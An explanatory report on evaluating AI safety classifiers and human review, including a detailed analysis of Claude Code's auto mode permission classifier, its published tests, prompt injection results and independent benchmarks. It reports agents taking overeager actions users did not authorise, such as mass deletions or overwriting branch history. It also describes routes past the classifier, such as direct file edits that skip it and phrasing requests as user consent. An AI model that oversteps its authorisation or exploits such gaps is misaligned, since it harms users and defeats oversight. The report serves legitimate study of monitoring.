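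A hospital simulation shows that a small increase in capacity can be enough. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts death within a year and prompts staff at Stanford Hospital to discuss a patient's wishes for future care. They simulated 5,000 days with an average of 9.4 patients a day, drawn from 178 admissions, of which a nurse had judged 29% suitable for the conversation. With time for one conversation a day, the hospital got just under half of the best possible benefit. With time for five, it got almost all of it, because few days had four or more suitable patients.

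That result is too optimistic for an AI classifier. Jung and colleagues limited only the number of correct flags that staff could handle each day, so false alarms used none of the capacity. In the coding agent's middle tier, 98.6% of escalations are false alarms, and reviewers can't rule them out without reading them.

The simulation also covered delay. When conversations took four days on average to complete, some patients went home first, and the benefit fell to 62.5% of the maximum. With three conversations a day, two days to complete each and one patient in ten declining, the hospital got about 66% of the maximum. Following up after discharge, with success in half of the missed cases, raised this to 76%. At every starting capacity, follow-up added more benefit than one extra daily conversation in hospital. For an agent, the equivalent is checking logs after an action has run, which helps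 only where the damage can be undone.

### How a shortage moves the cut points

When reviewers are scarce, reviewing one case also takes a review slot from another that needs it. The operator can account for this by raising R in the two formulas until the number of escalations fits the budget.

| Cost assigned to a review | Lower cut point | Upper cut point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 11.7% |
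| 5 | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| 7.7 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both cut points move towards 3.8%, so when reviewers are short, the operator should allow more actions and also block more. Raising only the lower cut point, which means reviewing the highest-scoring actions first, would use reviews on actions that the operator could block with less loss. A review saves 3 units on an action with a 10% probability of harm, but 6.6 on one with a 4% probability. Reviewing the highest-scoring actions first works in the invented middle tier only because its top 6,000 actions have a 3% rate of harm, still below 3.8%.

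Adjusting the cut points like this works only if the score is calibrated throughout the range between them.

### What a larger budget buys

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measures how recall grows with the review budget for AI agents that spend money. The budget is the share of clean sessions that detectors may flag for review. The benchmark has 20 classes of fraud and error, including overcharging by a genuine seller and splitting a payment to stay under a limit. Its traffic is synthetic, but the prices and failure rates come from real payment data. The researchers, who work at Gordon AI, set their own detectors' cut points on clean traffic and then measured recall on separate attacks.

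| Review budget | Recall over all classes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% did not improve the pooled detection rate. One likely reason is that the detectors' scores take only a few values, so the cut point can't always use the full budget. With a budget of 10%, they flagged only 6.5% of clean test sessions. Detection also varied widely by class. At that budget the detectors found every case of one class, in which a seller collects twice for the same purchase, but did no better than chance on eight of the 20 classes. Overcharging was among the eight because honest prices vary as much as dishonest ones. More reviewers would not help much with these eight classes, since the scores don't direct them to the right sessions. Each class had only about 30 test cases, so differences of less than about 19 percentage points may be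 due to chance.

The benchmark also includes a case where no review pays for itself. The median real payment was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Even if reviewers caught everything, the formula R/(cM) would put the lower cut point at 143, which no probability can reach. Running the detectors and reviews would cost more than seven times the value of the payments protected. At $0.10 a review, it would still cost 1.3 times that value.

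But the researchers put the break-even point near a median payment of $0.05, and at $5 the cost falls to about a fifth of the payments' value. For tiny payments, they suggest that a person review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of reviewing single payments. One review then covers many payments, which raises M in the formula.

### Reviewers who tire

So far the reviewers have caught 80% of harmful actions however many they read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates reviewers who get worse as the queue grows. It assumes that the share of dangerous actions a reviewer catches is

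max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of cases escalated so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th case, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and a fifth from the 65th on. The simulation runs the guard's scores for its 125 test actions through this formula, varying the cut point.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if all are escalated |
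|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under the paper's assumed formula, escalating everything lets more danger through than escalating about two thirds of the actions, because routine cases take reviewers' attention away from dangerous ones. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the formula, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The best escalation shares also don't carry over to ordinary traffic, because the paper's author judged 83 of the 125 test actions to need approval or a block.

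To see how far people might disagree about risk, the paper used a language model instead of human reviewers. The model labelled the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Agreement between the roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This disagreement shows that the labels are debatable, but it doesn't measure reviewer fatigue.

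Even a modest decline in reviewers' catch rate would matter to the coding agent's operator. Suppose reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions when they read all 18,000 in the middle tier, but 80% when they read 6,000. The month's total would be 87,500 if they read everything and 71,000 if they read only the 6,000 highest-scoring actions, which is a third of the work.

### Ranking cases by what a review would achieve

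Reviewers may also be better at some kinds of cases than others. Suppose one action is unreadable code with a 3% probability of harm, and reviewers catch only 20% of problems in such code. Another is a plain deletion command with a 1.5% probability of harm, and reviewers catch 90% of problems in such commands. Reviewing the first prevents an expected 1.5 units of harm (250 × 0.03 × 0.2) and reviewing the second prevents about 3.4, so a queue sorted by risk would put them in the wrong order.

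Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this idea on answers from an AI assistant. They built 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with deliberate errors. One queue ranked answers by the risk of being wrong. The other ranked them by

review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost of review.

The researchers set ease and impact by type of error. For example, a wrong number got the highest ease because the correct number is in the table, while a claim that overstates its scope got an ease of 0.09. All reviews had the same cost.

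With a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews, the two queues found almost the same number of wrong answers. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of them unreviewed, and ranking by value left 60.0%, the lowest possible with 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors in the value queue, compared with 43 in the risk queue, so ranking by value left a much smaller share of wrong answers uncorrected.

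| Review budget | Uncorrected, ranked by risk | Uncorrected, ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 55.6% |

The value queue gained by concentrating on errors that are easy to fix. At the 20% budget, it left 7% of the wrong numbers and all the overstated claims unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by impact, the value queue did worse than the risk queue. A gain was also likely from the start, because the type of error determined how easy a correction was assumed to be and largely determined whether it counted as possible. How well real reviewers would correct these answers is untested.

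Their outcome measure also doesn't count withholding a bad answer as a benefit when nobody can fix the answer. Someone reviewing an agent's action usually only needs to stop it, so the value of escalation depends on how reliably reviewers recognise the harm. If they rarely recognise it and the risk is above 3.8%, blocking is the better choice under the cost formulas. For the coding agent, escalation isn't worthwhile at any level of risk if reviewers catch less than about 10% of the harm.

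### When a model decides whether to ask

In the systems described so far, a classifier scores the risk of an action or an answer. Some other systems let the model doing the work decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study such models in *Act or Escalate?*, where the relevant probability is the model's own chance of being right rather than the chance of harm. A model that is almost certain a command is harmful has a high chance of being right, so it has little reason to escalate.

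Their rule compares the cost of a review with the cost of a wrong decision. The model should escalate when its probability of being right is below

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

If an error counts four times as much as a review, the model should act without review only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. With the coding agent's values of 1 for a review and 250 for an error, the threshold would be 99.6%. The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right and doesn't include an option to block.

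The researchers tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on records of human decisions. The main tasks were predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs the prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule for such cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

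DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the stated accuracy to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. It ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even at perfect accuracy. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, while GPT-5-nano's threshold of 91% is right if an error costs about 11 times as much. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold, so an operator who replaced one of these models with another could greatly change the number of escalations without changing any stated policy. The thresholds are rough because they come from straight-line fits, and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as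 accuracy rose.

The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the accuracy statement, measuring how often the model escalated, and finding the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, this self-estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the average hid errors in individual conditions, where the estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

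Prompting helped most when it combined two changes. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating when an error counted four times as much as a review.

| Model | No change | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

A choice is "right" here if it fitted the simple rule's accuracy on that kind of case, whether or not the particular prediction was correct.

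Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of a review. The fine-tuned model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of tests, including 100% on the film task, which was not in its training data.

Without the accuracy statement, the trained model's score fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but started from an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error counted four times as heavily as a review, which put the threshold close to the invented figure, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, so in deployment that estimate has to come from another source.

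A second model can estimate whether the first model's label is correct. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple regression to do this for a language model's moderation labels. It used the probabilities the language model gave its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. On a set of text posts labelled by GPT-4o-mini, the regression escalated 148 cases, compared with 331 for the best simple rule, which used the gap between the two most probable answers. The reported expected cost was $38 with the regression and $132 with the rule. On a harder set of videos, the regression cost no less than the best simple rule for three of the nine language models tested.

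The dollar figures make escalation look better than it was. The cost formula adds the cost of every missed error and subtracts the cost of every error that reviewers catch, so it counts the benefit of each catch twice. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so escalating pays only if more than 64% of the escalated labels are wrong. The published F1 scores imply that about 71% of the labels escalated by the regression were wrong, compared with about 35% for the simple rule. Counting each missed error and each review once gives a cost of about $118 for the regression and $207 for the simple rule, while trusting every label costs $127. The regression therefore costs much less than the simple rule, but only about 7% less than escalating nothing.

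## How can a report show which decisions changed?

A report can show which decisions changed by including a reclassification table, which compares the comparator's decisions with the classifier's for the same cases. The table needs separate columns for harmful and harmless cases, because changing "allow" to "block" corrects a mistake on a harmful case but makes one on a harmless case.

Suppose the coding agent's operator used to rely on a list of forbidden commands. The list flagged 600 harmful actions and 9,400 harmless ones each month, while the classifier flags 902 and 19,098. The operator runs both on the same month's actions to find out how much their flags overlap.

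| Decision | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 560 | 5,000 |
| Only the classifier flags | 342 | 14,098 |
| Only the list flags | 40 | 4,400 |
| Neither flags | 58 | 975,502 |

The two middle rows contain 18,880 changed decisions, 1.9% of the month's actions. Of these, 4,742 are improvements and 14,138 are new mistakes. Recall rises from 60% to 90%, but the classifier allows 40 harmful actions that the list caught, which recall alone doesn't show. Keeping the list alongside the classifier would catch these 40 but add 4,400 false alarms, or 110 per catch. This is worthwhile at a threshold of 0.5%, which treats one catch as worth 199 false alarms.

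The table also saves labelling work, because reviewers need to label only the 18,880 actions on which the list and the classifier disagree, or a random sample of them. Actions on which the two agree add equally to the true and false positive counts of both, so they cancel out of the comparison.

A large number of changed decisions is not evidence of improvement. In *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008) describe a model of heart disease in women that moved about 30% of them to a different risk category, although its AUROC rose only from 0.805 to 0.808. They also imagine a new model that moves 100 people from a 10–20% risk category to the one above 20%, after which 25 of them fall ill. The observed rate fits the new category, but they count only those 25 people as moved correctly and say the other 75 should have stayed. Whether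 the move was worthwhile depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case. At a 20% threshold, correctly flagging one person who falls ill is worth four false alarms, so the 25 correct flags outweigh the 75 false alarms.

*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* recommends comparing each model's predicted risks with the observed rate in each cell of the table. In the operator's table, 2.4% of the actions that only the classifier flags are harmful, so a calibrated classifier should have given them an average probability of harm of about 2.4%.

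### The net reclassification index

Pencina and colleagues proposed a single number for such tables, the net reclassification improvement, which others call the net reclassification index (NRI). They wanted a measure that would register useful new predictors even when the AUROC hardly moved. If "up" means a move to a higher tier and "down" a move to a lower one,

NRI = [P(up | harmful) − P(down | harmful)] + [P(down | harmless) − P(up | harmless)].

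For the operator's table, the harmful part is (342 − 40)/1,000, or 0.302, and the harmless part is (4,400 − 14,098)/999,000, or −0.010. The NRI is their sum, 0.292.

The sum is hard to interpret because its two parts have different denominators. It isn't a percentage of anything, and it can range from −2 to 2. *External validation of EPIC’s Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* compared two scores with SQLape, a tool for predicting which Swiss hospital patients will return unexpectedly.

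| Score | Part for readmitted patients | Part for other patients | NRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE+ | +1.01% | +3.27% | 0.042 |
| Epic | +71.54% | −67.24% | 0.043 |

The sums are almost equal, but the scores would affect a hospital very differently. LACE+ barely changed the balance in either group, while the Epic model moved most patients up, whether or not they came back.

Adding the parts of the NRI also fixes how many false alarms one catch is worth, without anyone choosing that number. In the coding agent's month, one harmful action is a thousandth of its group and one harmless action is 1/999,000 of its own, so one catch adds as much to the NRI as 999 false alarms subtract. The classifier adds 302 catches and 9,698 false alarms, or about 32 false alarms per catch. The NRI is 0.292 whichever threshold applies, although this change is an improvement at a 0.5% threshold and not at a 5% threshold,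 where one catch is worth only 19 false alarms.

With only two treatments, the parts of the NRI are the change in recall and the change in the false positive rate, with the sign of the second reversed. A report can use those familiar names and then calculate the change in net benefit. With three tiers, the NRI has the further problem that it counts every upward move equally, regardless of how far the case moves or what the treatments are. Under the costs assumed earlier for the coding agent, with reviewers who catch 80% of harmful actions, the moves have very different effects.

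| Move | Saving if the action is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allow to escalate | 199 | 1 |
| Escalate to block | 51 | 9 |
| Allow to block | 250 | 10 |

Researchers without agreed tiers often use a version of the net reclassification index (NRI) that counts any rise or fall in predicted risk, according to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*. A rise from 1.00% to 1.01% counts as much as one that changes the treatment. With this version, a miscalibrated model can also get a positive NRI from a marker that carries no information, as Pepe, Fang and colleagues proved in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*. Testing the model on fresh data doesn't reliably remove this bias, according to Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013) in *Net Reclassification Index*.

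Statistical significance is not much of a safeguard either. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* reports a warning that even an NRI below 0.01 may be statistically significant, and an operator with a million cases could easily get such a result. Pepe and Janes (2011), in *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification*, complained that the index had spread "like wildfire" before it was a rigorous technique. The table has none of these faults if the report prints its counts.

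### How auto mode replaces a permission prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. On 24 March 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026) reported the launch of auto mode, in which a classifier makes those decisions instead. The natural comparison is therefore between the classifier's decision and the user's answer to the same prompt.

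Most actions never reach the classifier. In the design Anthropic described at launch, Claude Code immediately runs tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those through version control. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model with more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The model then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares, and considers whether the user authorised the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to clean up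 branches does not authorise a mass deletion.

The model checks each action in up to two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it checks again, this time reasoning before it decides. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve. It also doesn't see the results of earlier commands, because an attacker could plant instructions in them, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or invented it.

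Auto mode either allows or blocks an action. After a block, the agent gets the reason and tries to find a safer way. Auto mode escalates to the user, who then takes over approvals, only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

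| Policy | False positives, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms or add misses, but it can't add false alarms or catch what the first stage missed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

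The 17% is imprecise because it corresponds to only nine misses in 52 actions, with a Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 of 52 actions, which is not a whole number, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions may matter more than their number. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier might do better or worse on them. The set also can't be used to fill in a reclassification table, because an employee's refusal was one of the criteria for inclusion. The share of the 52 that people stopped therefore reflects how Anthropic chose the cases.

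Anthropic does not report the base rate of dangerous actions. Per million actions, two assumed rates give these results.

| Base rate | Policy | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | First stage alone | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Both stages | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | First stage alone | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

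The uncertainty about misses hardly affects precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is 15% if recall is 70% and 19% if recall is 91%. The base rate matters far more, and it can change with how people phrase their requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user consented to. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%.

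The two stages also show how the NRI can mislead. Adding the second stage lowers recall by 10.4 percentage points and the false positive rate by 8.1, so the NRI is −0.023 and the second stage appears harmful. But at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it removes 80,919 false alarms and adds 104 misses per million cases, or 778 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. An operator who considers one catch worth 199 false alarms should therefore use the second stage.

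That ratio is debatable here. Anthropic says a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, and one missed deletion of a production database would surely do more harm than 778 retries. But repeated false alarms also interrupt the user. With 8.5% of harmless actions blocked, a session would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average, and the user would have to go back to approving prompts.

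### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that provides the paired decisions that the 52 actions can't. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

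| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the tester and classifier disagree, and the other two can be found by subtraction. Replacing the tester with the classifier changes 806 decisions, 800 of them for the better, and raises recall from 13.6% to 89%. Stopping a command if either objected would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

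This is strong evidence that inattentive approval catches little, but it covers only the harmful half of a reclassification table. Every test command was dangerous, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. Rough figures for the harmless half have to come from other data. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts. If nearly all prompts are harmless, people refuse roughly 3% of harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for the classifier in March. But the two rates cover different actions, and a user may refuse a harmless command because they want the work done differently.

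The testers also had less at stake than most users. They worked in an environment built for the study and would have lost nothing of their own if a file were destroyed. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. People protecting their own code might well catch more than 13.6%. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for both the testers and the classifier to judge than borderline ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If the vendor reused a few dozen, the 89% is less certain than it would be with 1,053 independent cases.

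Many real users would never have seen the prompt. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In auto mode, Claude Code stops applying the broadest of these standing permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python script. Commands covered by those permissions were always allowed before, so every block of such a command is a changed decision.

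### Manual and auto mode sessions in production

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10 or more, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

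These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made a session more likely to be flagged. If the pipeline instead flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the true gap would be larger than the published gap.

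Users also chose whether to use auto mode at the time, and Anthropic advised them to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves. Some manual sessions may therefore have contained more harm because they involved riskier work. But auto mode lets the agent work for longer without a pause, which gives it more opportunities to do harm in a session. A reader also can't calculate an interval without the number of sessions in each group.

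A later comparison of this kind may be even harder to interpret. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August, and from version 2.1.283 it is the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The people who still approve actions by hand will increasingly be those who chose to do so. Giving the new default to a random subset of accounts first would have avoided this problem.

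### The outside tests that Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic sells the product and ran or paid for the March tests, the experiment with testers and the production comparison. *Overeager Coding Agents* makes the related criticism that vendors' self-tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. For its August report, Anthropic also brought in two outside firms.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against a first set, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Reporting gains and losses separately is good practice because the net figure alone doesn't show the newly missed attacks. But these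 cases were all attacks, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless actions.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. It tried each one ten times on each model.

| Agent and model | Successful attacks without the permission check | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
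| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic emphasised that none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. The mode contributed little to this result. If the average in the left-hand column covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the automatic check lowered the number of successes from about 137 to 42 of 720. The check therefore made a larger difference in Codex, although Claude Code had the better final result. The attackers had tuned their injections on an earlier Claude model, so attacks tuned on the current models might succeed more often.

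The blogger Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster with coding agents during 2026, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Four months before Anthropic's August report, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) in Hong Kong and Zurich published a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The user's aim is clear in each request, but its scope may not be. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the agent must leave similarly named jobs alone. Each request has a fixed list of the targets the user has authorised.

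The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode on simulated systems. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a language model judged each against the list. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
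| File edits that skip it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 74% to 87%. Auto mode blocked 19% of the unsafe actions and 20% of the safe ones, so it did not separate the two on these requests. Just over half of the actions it blocked were unsafe, about the same share as among all the actions.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% are not comparable, and several differences help explain the gap. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions had gone far enough for somebody to refuse or flag them. The classifier may need to know who owns each of two similar jobs to tell them apart, but it doesn't see the command output that would show this. The benchmark also counts any action on an unauthorised target as unsafe, while Anthropic's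 rules are aimed at serious damage.

File edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited the record directly. Claude Code allows such edits without sending them to the classifier. Editing a file that lists jobs wouldn't cancel a job on a remote cluster in an ordinary software project, so the benchmark probably overstates how often this matters, but it is a gap in projects whose files control live systems.

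Retries inflated the number of false positives. When auto mode blocked a legitimate command to restart several services, the agent tried restarting them one at a time, and each further block counted as another false positive. Restarts produced 13 of the 22 false positives. Auto mode was stricter when requests concerned production systems. Its miss rate was 75%, compared with 88% for low-risk requests, but its false positive rate was 35%, compared with 9%.

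For a direct comparison, the researchers ran the same requests with permission checks turned off. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. Safe completions rose by five on tasks that involved restarting services and fell by one on tasks that involved removing stored files. They ran each request only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

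These findings cover one model on invented systems in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. The gap for file edits seems to have remained. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which ran a later version of Claude Code, notes that edits allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier. That test used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results don't measure the system Anthropic's customers get.

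Outsiders have trouble measuring auto mode because Anthropic doesn't offer it separately from Claude Code. To test an action, *Ajar* (2026) had to get the agent to propose it, and had to leave out any action the agent never proposed. Auto mode blocked some actions when the instruction to propose them was in the system prompt, but allowed all of them when the instruction was in the user's message, presumably because it treated the message as consent. A tester could therefore get very different miss rates from the same actions by changing who appears to have asked for them.

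*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests that dependence directly. Each of its 40 scenarios presents an operation in four versions with different authorisation, which gives 160 cases. Because the user has permission in only some versions, neither always blocking nor always allowing gets every case right. Running the same test on both auto mode and people who approve prompts would provide data for both halves of the reclassification table.

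## How can one tell whether the changed decisions reduced harm?

Blocking an action reduces harm only if the harm would have happened without the block and doesn't happen with it. A reclassification table doesn't test for this, because it counts every harmful action that the classifier newly blocks as an improvement. The classifier can be right about an action without preventing any harm. The coding agent may have deleted the files before the alarm came. It may have tried to copy a customer database without having the password, so the attempt would have failed anyway. Or stopping it halfway through a database upgrade may do more damage than letting it finish.

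### The value of an intervention

The value of an intervention is the difference between the outcomes without it and with it:

value of acting = expected loss if nobody acts − expected loss if somebody acts.

The second loss includes any harm or lost benefit from intervening. A risk score estimates only how likely harm is if nobody intervenes, so it covers only the first loss. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the risk scores that American judges see when deciding bail. The paper divides cases into four groups by what would happen under each decision. For an agent's actions, the groups would be as follows.

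| Group | If the action runs | If the operator blocks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No harm | No harm | Listing the files in a folder |
| Preventable | Harm | No harm | Deleting the only copy of a database |
| Hopeless | Harm | Harm | A leak that the agent completes by another route |
| Backlash | No harm | Harm | An upgrade that breaks if it stops halfway |

The risk of harm without a block is the preventable share plus the hopeless share, and a block reduces that risk by the preventable share minus the backlash share. Suppose two kinds of action each have a 30% risk. In the first kind, 28% are preventable and 2% are hopeless, so blocking lowers the risk by 28 percentage points. In the second, 5% are preventable, 25% are hopeless and 4% are backlash, so blocking lowers it by one point. A perfectly calibrated classifier would score both kinds 0.30. With the losses assumed earlier,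 250 for a harmful action and 10 for a wrong block, blocking reduces the expected loss by 63 units per action of the first kind and increases it by 4.5 per action of the second.

Nobody can tell for certain which group a single action belongs to, because the action either runs or doesn't. Only averages over many cases can show the value of blocking.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call the missing outcomes the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which must make a loan to learn whether the applicant would repay it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. If a judge's decision keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime.

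The 650 "harmful" actions in the coding agent's high tier never ran, so their outcomes are also unknown and the label is a reviewer's judgement. A reviewer can often see that a command would delete a database, which is easier than predicting a defendant's behaviour, but may not know whether a backup existed or whether the command would have worked.

Actions in the low tier run and some do harm, but few people check for it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a similar gap in child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes only in cases they decided to investigate.

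Ignoring the gap can make a good classifier appear to miss most harm. If the operator counted only actions that ran and did harm, the data would include the 98 in the low tier but not the 650 that were correctly blocked.

Statistical corrections help only under strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers know things the records leave out, the data give only a range of possible answers for the losses it studies. To get a single figure, it assumes that the recorded facts account for any link between decisions and outcomes, and that every kind of case had some chance of either decision. A fixed score cutoff breaks the second assumption, since no action above it ever runs. Actions just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so comparing them can show the value of blocking an action there,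 but not at much higher scores.

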